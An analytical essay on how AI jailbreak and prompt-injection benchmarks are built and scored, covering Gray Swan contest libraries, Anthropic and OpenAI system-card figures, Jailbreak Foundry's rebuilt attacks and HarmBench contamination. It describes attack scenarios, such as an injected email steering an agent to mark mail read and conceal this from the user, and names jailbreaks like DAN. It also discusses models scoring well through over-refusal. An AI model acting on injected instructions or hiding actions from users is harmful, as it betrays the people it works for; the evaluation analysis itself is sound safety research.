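The scoring is strict because a model passes a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If each attempt has an independent probability p of eliciting unsafe help, the model passes with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 1% of attempts passes about 90% of the time when n is 10, but only about 37% when n is 100. This scoring suits the threat of a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

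It also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A perfectly safe model would get the same 37% if the judge wrongly marked 1% of its responses as unsafe. OpenAI warned in July that at high budgets both the model and the judge have to be right every time, and that it expected the results to vary more. Earlier, when GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on the older jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the judge and the rest to what looked like a real decline on some requests for illicit help.

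OpenAI has published the multi-turn results as curves. In March, it reported a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In July, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described the results as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. In September, Astra did better than all earlier models. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on.

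This is the best evidence in the cards that Astra really is harder to jailbreak. Astra could not have done well just by being newer than the attacks, because the attackers could adapt to it and it had not been trained against them. However, the strategies still came from earlier exercises, and someone who spent weeks on Astra might find better ones.

A model can also do well on any jailbreak test by refusing too much. OpenAI suspects that this explains some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores. This is less likely for Astra, which avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless biology requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol and 95.8% for Luna. Astra also did better than Sol on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Its estimated ASR over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

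## Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks: attacks kept from competitions

The Gray Swan test in which Astra did better than Sol began as a public contest. Gray Swan pays people to attack AI agents, keeps some of the successful attacks, and replays them on later models. OpenAI and Anthropic quote the results in their system cards. An attack can be included in the test only if it succeeded against a model in the contest, so every later score depends partly on which models were in the contest and which successful attacks Gray Swan kept.

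### From contest to benchmark

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest behind the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Indirect injections are hidden in content the agent reads rather than typed by the user. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controls the text of one email and tries to make the agent mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed the manipulation from the user in its final reply. A program checked what the agent did, and a language model scored what it told the user.

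Participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact repeats, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

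These rates depend on the participants as well as the models. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the total includes every draft that someone tried and abandoned. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants would not pick targets by reputation. Participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate until the contest ended, which suggests that they had not run out of attacks to find. In OpenAI's copy of the contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in most of the scenarios where people had failed.

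To build the benchmark, the team took up to nine successful attacks for each model-scenario pair, for a total of 2,679. An attack had to work on only one model. The limit of nine only partly keeps attacks on the weakest models from filling the benchmark. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro made up about 19% of all successes in the contest and 13% of the benchmark (344 attacks), while attacks on Opus 4.5 made up about 0.7% of successes and 1.6% of the benchmark (44 attacks).

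The team removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text, model and scenario all matched another's exactly, so near-copies stayed in. One participant made 63 successful attacks by slightly varying a single template, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who taught a model to recognise that template could improve the model's results in half the scenarios.

Gray Swan does not publish the full set, but it has released 95 of the attacks. All 95 worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model. Choosing attacks this way is a sensible precaution, but it means that anyone who runs the public attacks on those closed models will find that the models resist nearly all of them.

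### Which models the selection favours

Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 attacks on the 13 contest models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot process images. Attacks succeeded much more often than in the contest, with rates from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, because every attack in the library had already worked at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the easiest model to attack in the contest, but in the replay attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, less often than against Qwen or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

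A library filled mostly with attacks that beat weak models gives strong models better scores. The attacks that had beaten Qwen succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. If Gray Swan had taken equal numbers of attacks from every source, Opus 4.5 would have scored worse.

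Being in the contest also raised Opus's measured rate, because the library includes attacks that people developed against it. Its 2.5% is about 67 successes. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on their original target at least half the time, so at least 22 of the 67 probably came from the 44 attacks first found against Opus. Without those 44, its rate would be about 1.7% or less.

A model that was not in the contest has no such attacks against it. This gives Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, an advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attack success rate was 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the advantage is too small to explain the gap. Even if all 344 such attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again and none had worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the rates over the remaining 2,335 attacks would still be about 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% for Gemini 3 Pro.

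Later editions have a stricter selection rule. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic introduced an edition from a newer contest, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected for "high transferability across target models". Anthropic did not define "high", and it is unclear whether Anthropic, Gray Swan or all the partners selected the attacks.

Requiring transfer removes attacks that exploit one model's quirks and probably favors attacks that beat strong models. But it also makes a model with unusual weaknesses look safer than it is, because the benchmark excludes attacks that work only on that model. The contest models are still at a disadvantage, since the attacks had to beat several of them and some will have done so by luck. Anthropic warns that scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in the contest, are not directly comparable with the rest.

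The warning may also apply to Sonnet 5, the successor of Sonnet 4.6, because Li found a penalty for relatives of the models used for filtering. However, after the first contest Gray Swan gave participating labs the attacks on their own models to help them improve robustness. A lab that trains on those attacks will do better on the next test if the new attacks resemble the old ones. The penalty would make Claude models look worse and the training would make them look better, and the published scores are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

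For the Sonnet 5 card, Gray Swan also ran a week-long contest in which people attacked the current models directly in 11 new scenarios. Attempts succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% against GPT-5.5. None of these models could benefit from being newer than the attacks, so Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 does not come only from how Gray Swan and its partners selected the stored attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may have included some, so this difference would, if anything, have helped GPT-5.5.

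### Success within k attempts

Gray Swan's benchmarks report the chance that at least one of k attempts works, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. With p = 10% and ten attempts, this chance is about 65%. But p differs between a benchmark's scenarios. Suppose there are two scenarios, one where attacks work 20% of the time and one where they never work. The average for a single attempt is still 10%. With ten attempts, the attacker has an 89% chance in the first scenario and none in the second, so the average is about 45%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

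Averaging over unequal scenarios generally gives a lower figure than putting the average p into the formula, because the first few attempts add more than later ones. The table compares the two figures for several models. ART (Agent Red Teaming) is an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and its figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The IPI figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026.

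| Model and benchmark | One attempt | k | Formula with the average p | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The gaps suggest that a few scenarios produce many of the successes. Attempts that are not independent would produce similar gaps, for example if the attacker repeats an attack that never works on that model. Single attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. If every attempt had that same independent chance, 100 attempts would almost always include a success, but the attacker still failed in more than a third of cases.

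A ranking can therefore depend on k. Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7, both with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. By that measure, Opus 4.7 was three times as robust. But Shade succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 24 against Opus 4.7.

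The choice of scenarios also matters more as k grows. At high k, the score approaches the share of scenarios that the stored attacks can break at all, because a scenario with any real weakness counts as almost a full success. Adding or dropping a few scenarios can then change the score more than a real improvement in the model would.

### Retiring ART

ART was also built from a contest. According to Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, thousands of people attacked current models, and Gray Swan kept a subset of attacks with particularly high transfer rates. So even the earlier benchmark selected attacks by transfer rate, unlike the set that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

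Scores dropped quickly after Opus 4.5. The May 2026 card gives these rates within 100 attempts:

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Mythos Preview, a more capable Claude model from April 2026, did better still. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of its system card, reports an attack success rate of 4.8% within 100 attempts. For a single attempt, the summary's text gives 0.1%, but its description of the chart gives 0.6%. Either single-attempt figure is roughly what we would expect if nearly all the successes came from one of ART's 19 scenarios.

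The fall from Opus 4.5's 63% may partly reflect a different edition of the benchmark. Anthropic published two ART charts for Opus 4.5, one with only indirect injections and one that added jailbreaks and direct injections, which raised the success rate for every model. The Decoder's figures could come from either chart. Anthropic later dropped the direct attacks to focus on third parties who hijack an agent, and the rates in the table cover only indirect injections. If the 63% comes from the combined chart, some of the apparent progress came from removing the attacks that worked best.

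By May, Anthropic was calling ART less informative because its models' failure rates were near the floor, where measurements are noisy, and the attacks and scenarios dated from earlier models. ART has 19 scenarios, so going from never failing to always failing in just one adds 5.3 points, more than the 3.6-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. ART also covered only agents that use software tools, not ones that write code or operate a computer screen. Anthropic last reported ART with Sonnet 5 in June.

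These are good reasons, but they apply mainly to Claude. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that in April, attackers still beat the weakest Gemini model 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts. A test that is saturated for one developer's models can still separate those of other developers, so readers following Gemini's progress lose a useful series when Anthropic stops publishing it. ART also seems to have ranked recent Claude models correctly. It placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, as did a live contest in May in which people attacked all three directly.

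A low ART score was no longer a reliable sign that a model would resist other attacks, though. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, which was still ART at the time. But on Anthropic's own browser test, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against the model when it ran without safeguards.

Anthropic handled the change of benchmark fairly well. The June card charts several models on both ART and the IPI benchmark, so readers can compare the same model's results on the old and new tests. OpenAI did not do this when it retired its own injection tests. The two scales still differ, however, because Anthropic reported ART for up to 100 attempts and reports the IPI benchmark for up to 15. Opus 4.8's 9.6% on ART and 5.5% on the IPI benchmark therefore do not mean that it became more robust between May and July.

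### Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's July card reports an attack success rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark. OpenAI's September card for Astra reports 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts on a benchmark with the same name, but the two tests differ in several ways.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 |
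| Source | contest in the first quarter of 2026 | contests in the first quarter and April 2026 |
| Safeguards on Sol | public endpoint, which may or may not include them | not given |
| Reasoning setting | extended thinking for all models | not given |
| Version of Sol | available in July | possibly a later one |

The new attacks alone could account for the gap. Suppose the larger set contains all 1,130 earlier attacks, Sol's rate on those stayed at 20.0%, and every attack counts equally. Sol's rate on the 680 added attacks would then have to be about 39%. That is high but plausible, since GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 43.9% on the July edition. OpenAI averages over scenarios, so the exact figure depends on how many scenarios the April contest added.

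Safeguards could also explain some of the difference. If Sol's public endpoint had a filter in July and OpenAI tested the bare model in September, the second score would be higher even on identical attacks. The reasoning setting could also matter. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, Kimi K2 had an ASR of 30% with thinking and 35% without. The true effect may be larger, because the thinking version was in the contest and had 211 of its own attacks in the library, while the other had none. OpenAI may also have tested a later version of Sol.

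Astra's 8.5% in September can't be compared directly with the scores in Anthropic's July ranking, because they come from different editions of the benchmark. At face value, Astra would rank behind Opus 5, at 2.0%, and well ahead of the best non-Claude model, Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Sol is the only model with a published score on both editions, and its rate is 1.35 times as high on the newer one. Scaling Opus 5's 2.0% by the same factor gives 2.7%, still far below Astra's rate. This assumes that the newer attacks raise the rates of Sol and Opus 5 by the same proportion, which is doubtful given how differently attacks transferred to strong and weak models in the first contest. Gray Swan could settle the matter by running Opus 5 and Astra on the same 1,810 attacks with the same settings.

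Some of the fall from Sol's 27.0% to Astra's 8.5% may come from safeguards and not from the model. OpenAI describes the version of Astra in this test as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" and does not describe Sol that way. The safeguards are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Astra also made a large gain on OpenAI's own GPT-Red test.

### Anthropic's browser test

Anthropic also maintains its own attack library for agents that use a web browser. It introduced the test with Opus 4.5 and has replaced the attacks with stronger ones whenever its models came close to resisting them all. After the latest replacement, attacks succeeded more often against two models tested on both sets. On an older set, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 environments and against Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. On the new set of 129 environments, they succeeded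 against Mythos Preview in 14% and against Sonnet 4.6 in 76% (with extended thinking). The number of attempts per environment may also have changed.

For the new set, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers and kept the 129 environments out of its models' training. The red-teamers adapted their attacks only to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on the other models, with ten attempts per environment. The test is therefore static for every model except Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's cards present it as adaptive. It may miss weaknesses specific to the other models, as Anthropic acknowledged in May.

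The choice of target may have affected the comparison between Opus 4.7 and its successor. The table gives both models' ASRs with extended thinking and without safeguards, within 100 attempts for ART and per attempt for the rest.

| Test | Models used to find the attacks | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | earlier contest models | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding (Shade) | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older | 2.34% | 7.03% |
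| Computer use (Shade) | not given | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Browser | Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.8 looks less robust than Opus 4.7 on the first three tests and more robust on the fourth, the only one whose attacks came from people working on Opus 4.7. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement confined to browsers. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 overall in the live contest in May, but only a third of the scenarios involved a browser. As with Astra and Sol, a second set of attacks aimed at the newer model would help separate the two explanations.

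Two months later, Opus 5 scored 3.70% on the same 129 environments. Part of the fall from 31.5% could be due to the age of the attacks, or to weaknesses that Opus 5 does not share with Opus 4.7. But newer models do not always do better on this set. Mythos 5 scored 29.7%, far worse than the older Mythos Preview at 5.9%, while Sonnet 5 scored 0.93%. Opus 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a live contest for Opus 5, a check that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had already passed.

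Most readers will have seen the success rate of zero that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported across the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result is for Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which checks incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. It is a fair measure of the protected product, but it isn't comparable to the 31.5% that Opus 4.8 scored without safeguards. With auto mode, Opus 4.8 scored 0.08%, or one successful attempt out of 1,290.

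## Published jailbreak collections: thirty attacks run on ten models

Gray Swan gets its attacks from contests. Many other libraries, including the MLCommons one, take most of theirs from research papers, which limits those attacks to what researchers chose to publish. For *Jailbreak Foundry*, a team from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne rebuilt thirty published attacks and ran them on ten models. Some of the attacks never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time, so the model's overall score depends heavily on which papers a curator includes.

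### Requests and attacks

Researchers use "benchmark" for both collections of harmful requests and collections of attacks. A harmful request is one a model should refuse, such as a question about how to build a bomb. An attack is a method for getting the model to answer anyway, and a tester can usually apply the same attack to any request.

AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 along with a new attack, is best known as a list of requests, and it made testing on large numbers of requests common. HarmBench followed in early 2024 with clearer rules for running and scoring automated attacks, though many researchers use only its requests. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, added a public store of attack prompts, fixed test settings and a leaderboard. Some later collections concentrate on the attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), for example, collects 19 attack methods and tests 14 models.

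Requests and attacks go out of date separately. A developer can train a model to refuse the AdvBench requests, or train it to recognise a well-known attack regardless of the request inside it. Either will lower the model's ASR. Testing the model with new requests will reveal only the first kind of training, and testing it with new attacks will reveal only the second.

### The publication filter

Researchers write up the jailbreaks that work, so nearly every published attack succeeded on some model of its time, but none had to work on later models. Each year, researchers therefore select for attacks that exploit the weaknesses of that year's models, much like the curator who keeps only the attacks that beat model A.

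*Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt thirty published attacks and compared each with the original paper's main result on the newest GPT model that paper had tested. For 28 of the thirty, that model was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When *Jailbreak Foundry* later ran all thirty attacks on ten models, they succeeded 74.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 29.5% of the time on GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, after most of the papers. Some of that 45-point gap exists because an attack that failed on GPT-4 and GPT-4o would probably never have reached the collection.

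The judge is part of the filter too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack called PAP had an average ASR of 52.7% under one scoring procedure and 6.7% under another. A researcher using the lenient procedure would have had a paper, and one using the strict procedure probably would not. Across eight attacks and three models, the average ASR was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on the procedure. (The ranking of attacks changed with the procedure, but the same model, Vicuna, was the most vulnerable under all three.)

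Once an attack is public, developers can train against it. The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that ChatGPT users began passing around in late 2022. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes ASRs for DAN and for the same kind of harmful request with no attack at all, with one try each:

| Model | Plain request | With DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 30.2% | 55.6% |
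| Llama 3 | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| Llama 2 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0% | 0.2% |

On the last three models, DAN is less likely to get a harmful answer than a plain request, probably because the developers trained these models to refuse anything that looks like DAN. If so, GPT-4o's 0% shows that it recognises a famous prompt but is little evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar one. GPT-3.5 would also look fairly robust if judged only by its 10.8%, although nearly a third of the plain requests succeed against it. Running the plain requests alongside the attacks, as MLCommons does, takes little extra work and reveals this problem.

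### Rebuilding the attacks

The Jailbreak Foundry system uses AI agents to turn a paper into a working program. One agent plans the work from the paper and any published code, another writes the program, and an auditor checks it line by line. This takes 28 minutes on average. Before using the program on other models, the team runs it under the original paper's conditions to see whether it gets a similar ASR.

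This check matters because an old attack can fail on a new model if the model resists it or if the person who rebuilt the attack made a mistake. Such mistakes can greatly lower the ASR. When the team replaced the planning agent's usual model with a weaker one, the ASR of one attack, GTA, fell from 100% to 46%. For five attacks, the average ASR was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the original code. The papers reported an average of 77.0%.

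After the check, the team ran all thirty attacks on the ten models with the same AdvBench requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. Published ASRs cannot be compared this way. The team's *Jailbreak Foundry* slides give the example of two attacks with reported rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The papers had used different requests, models and attack procedures, so nobody could tell from those figures which attack was stronger.

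Each attack was run with the settings from its own paper, and some used far more computing power or many more tries than others. This makes the thirty attacks hard to rank, but it does not favour any of the ten models.

### How much the list of attacks matters

Twenty of the thirty attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. Among the models whose average success rate is given in the paper's text, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest, at 78.8%, and every attack succeeded against it at least half the time. Almost any selection of attacks would show that a model like this is vulnerable.

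The selection matters much more for the two most robust models. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including DeepInception, TAP and AIM, all of which were in circulation by the end of 2023. But AIR, an attack from 2024, succeeded 78% of the time, and two versions of JAIL-CON, from an October 2025 paper, succeeded 90% and 94% of the time. The average success rate on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, is only 9.13%, and half the attacks never worked on it. However, Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS 51.1%. Without those two attacks, the model's average would be 5.0%.

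If the collection had left out the JAIL-CON paper, GPT-5.1's average attack success rate would have been 25.0% instead of 29.5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's would have been between 77% and 81%, because each version of the JAIL-CON attack must have succeeded against it between 50% and 100% of the time. GPT-5.1's advantage would therefore have grown from 49 points to between 52 and 56. GPT-5.1 would still have looked more resistant than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the size of the measured improvement depends partly on one paper.

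Some of the team's more detailed conclusions depend entirely on that paper. One is that on GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variations succeed more often (50.9%) than attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers (26.8%). But only five attacks are in the first group, and two of them are the versions of JAIL-CON. The other three average 23.5%, which would reverse the finding. Attacks that disguise the request, such as by encoding or scrambling it, succeed 26.0% of the time on GPT-5.1 with JAIL-CON included and 11.3% without it.

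A curator can also raise one model's score while lowering another's. Three of the thirty attacks write the request as code, a database query or some other structured text. They succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. If such attacks made up half the collection instead of a tenth, and succeeded at the same rates, GPT-5.1's average would rise from 29.5% to about 45%, and GPT-OSS-120B's would fall from 9.1% to about 6%. A library built around Mousetrap would do the opposite. GPT-5.1's rate on that attack is at most about 71%, given the group average above, so GPT-OSS-120B is the weaker model there.

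The slides count 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone, so thirty attacks are a small part of what researchers have published. This matters if the thirty are not typical in how much better newer models resist them, and they may not be, because the team chose and rebuilt attacks by its own rules.

### Which papers were eligible, and which attacks got repairs

The team considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. This let the team compare each rebuilt attack with a published figure, but it excluded attacks tested only on other requests. The study also covers only text attacks that do not need access to a model's internal workings.

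The thirty attacks do not include ActorBreaker, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included it among the thirteen attacks they ran on ten models for *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge", which is a type of survey common in security research. ActorBreaker succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 53% on OpenAI's later o1-mini, a fall of 17 points. Over all thirteen attacks, the success rate fell 42 points, from 59.2% to 16.8%. A library without attacks like ActorBreaker will therefore tend to make a model like o1-mini look like a bigger improvement over GPT-3.5-Turbo.

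The repairs could bias the results in a different way. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published ASR, the team had another AI agent look for errors, and kept the new version if it did at least as well. The team did not correct attacks that scored higher than the original, by as much as 20 points. Correcting only shortfalls is understandable, since a large one often means the program has a bug, but it raises ASRs on average. Because the team checked nearly all the attacks on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, it also selected the repairs for success on those older models.

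The repairs had a small effect. They reduced the average shortfall of the six worst attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the average ASR of all thirty by about 1.7 points. The rebuilt attacks had ASRs 0.26 points higher than the published ones on average, and would have been about 1.5 points lower without the repairs. Both differences are far too small to explain the 45-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

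The close match also means that luck probably explains little of the older models' poor performance. If researchers had mostly published lucky results, the rebuilt attacks should have done much worse than the originals, even on the same models. But the attacks could still fit the particular weaknesses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and we cannot test for that by rerunning them on those models.

Some evidence suggests that fit isn't the whole explanation. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came out in 2025, about a year after GPT-4o, and the team used a GPT model, not Qwen3-14B, for any checks of these attacks. Qwen3-14B should therefore have benefited from the publication filter in much the same way as GPT-5.1, yet the attacks succeeded against it 71.4% of the time. Being newer than the models on which researchers developed the attacks isn't enough to give a model a low ASR. OpenAI must have done something to make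 GPT-5.1 more resistant, perhaps partly by training on these attacks or ones like them.

### What a cut-off date changes

Xu and colleagues give the year of each of their attacks, which makes it possible to see what would happen if a curator stopped adding new ones. Five of the thirteen date from 2023 and eight from 2024 or 2025. These are the average ASRs for four of the models, using requests from HarmBench:

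| Model | Attacks from 2023 | Attacks from 2024–25 | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.2% | 56.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 18.8% | 45.3% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| o1-mini | 19.3% | 15.2% | 16.8% |

In a library that closed at the end of 2023, Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, would appear 45 points more robust than GPT-3.5-Turbo and about as robust as o1-mini. On the later attacks, it leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by only 11 points and trails o1-mini by 30. This kind of error is expected when a library isn't updated.

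Part of the effect may come from a fault in the test. The ReNeLLM attack never worked on Qwen2.5-Max with the 200 HarmBench requests, but it worked 66% of the time with a different set of requests. The same change raised the success rate of the LLM-Adaptive attack from 0% to 74%. Alibaba may have trained the model on HarmBench, or something may have gone wrong in the HarmBench runs. But replacing both zeros with the higher figures would give average success rates of 32% for the 2023 attacks and 54.5% for the later ones, so leaving out the later attacks would still make the model look safer.

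Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the reverse pattern because of a single attack. ReNeLLM dates from 2023, but it succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and 68.5% on o1-mini, more often than any of the other twelve attacks. Without it, the 2023 attacks would average 18.6% on Claude, almost the same as the later ones. A curator who retired ReNeLLM because of its age, without testing whether it still worked, would have removed the attack that worked best on two of the most robust models in the test.

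### Have newer models just seen the test?

HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so developers could have trained later models on its requests. Xu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this explains why some newer models do so much better.

First they wrote a new set of requests, checked that these overlapped little with HarmBench in wording or meaning, and ran the same thirteen attacks with them. Then they took two models they classed as older than HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained them on HarmBench to see whether this would make them as robust as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives average ASRs over the thirteen attacks.

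| Models | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two, trained on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The newer models' advantage over the original older ones was 40.2 points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new requests. If o1-mini and Claude had only learned to refuse the HarmBench requests, most of that advantage should have disappeared when the requests changed. Even after training on HarmBench, the older models remained more vulnerable than the newer ones. These results are good evidence that the newer models' gains are partly real.

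The training experiment is less reassuring than the first one. Training on a single public benchmark closed 27.9 points of the 40.2-point gap between these old and new models, more than two thirds of it. For GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on known jailbreak prompts, the training closed the whole gap. The ASR fell from 87.5% to 6% on Qwen and from 74.5% to 0% on Mistral, compared with 9% on o1-mini and 0% on Claude. On a library made up of attacks like GPTFuzzer, a developer could match the best newer models with very little work.

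Xu and colleagues report that the training helped almost as much on the new requests, by 26.1 points, which would mean that the older models had learned something more general than a list of requests to refuse. But that figure probably reflects a copying mistake, because the thirteen results for the trained Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench. Mistral's results fell by 35.4 points on HarmBench and 18.2 on the new requests, so by that measure only about half the benefit carried over.

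Leaving out LLM-Adaptive also reduces the remaining gap between the trained older models and the newer ones on HarmBench from 12.3 points to 7.6. This attack is designed to use a model's token probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but many companies do not provide them for their closed models. In the main HarmBench results, LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on all five open-weight models and at most 5% on four of the five closed ones. Some of that difference may therefore come from whether the attacker could see the probabilities rather than from how well the models resisted.

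### Which newer models, and which kind of bias

The 40.2 and 36.0 points also come from a favourable pair of newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Xu and colleagues had picked out as the most robust in their main results. They tested nine models on both sets of requests, four they call older and five they call newer. The newer five had an average ASR 15 points lower on HarmBench but only 6 points lower on the new requests. Two of them, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, had averages above 60% on both, no better than the older models. The experiments therefore support the claim that some developers have made their models much more robust, but give little support to the claim that models in general improved over this period.

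The exact figures are also uncertain for other reasons. The paper's two tables of results for the new requests give different figures for some of the same models. With the other table, the advantage of o1-mini and Claude falls from 36.0 points to 31.6. Xu and colleagues class Qwen2.5-7B as an older model, but it came out several months after HarmBench and may have had some exposure itself, which would make exposure look less important than it is. Still, none of these problems would eliminate a gap of more than 30 points.

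A more basic limitation is that the new dataset changed only the requests, while every experiment used the same thirteen attacks. The first experiment can therefore rule out memorised requests as the main reason for the two newer models' advantage, but it can't rule out training against known attacks. A model trained to recognise PAIR or GPTFuzzer would do well with both sets of requests. The publication filter also remains, because most of these attacks first had to succeed on models older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

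Xu and colleagues think that the robust models improved because they reason about safety rules before answering, because outside testers attacked them before release, and because their developers use several layers of protection. They did not test these explanations separately. Outside testing could produce broad robustness or a long list of patched attacks, depending on what the developers did with the findings. Finding out which it produced would require repeating the experiment with attacks that the newer models' developers could not have known about. Systems like Jailbreak Foundry make it easier to keep adding new papers, but the attacks in those papers were still selected for publication based on how well they worked on the models of their own year.

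Results from testers who can invent new attacks suggest that some of the improvement extends beyond published attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers still jailbroke every system they tried. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, but those for other harmful content took only about 10 minutes.

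## Fixed attacks compared with attackers who adapt

The institute's testers look for new attacks on each system, which avoids both the main bias of a frozen library and the bias of a library built from an older model's failures. But the result depends on who the attackers are, what tools they have and when they give up, which also change from year to year.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

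In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with stored attacks or with general-purpose attack programs that had little computing power and were not adjusted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

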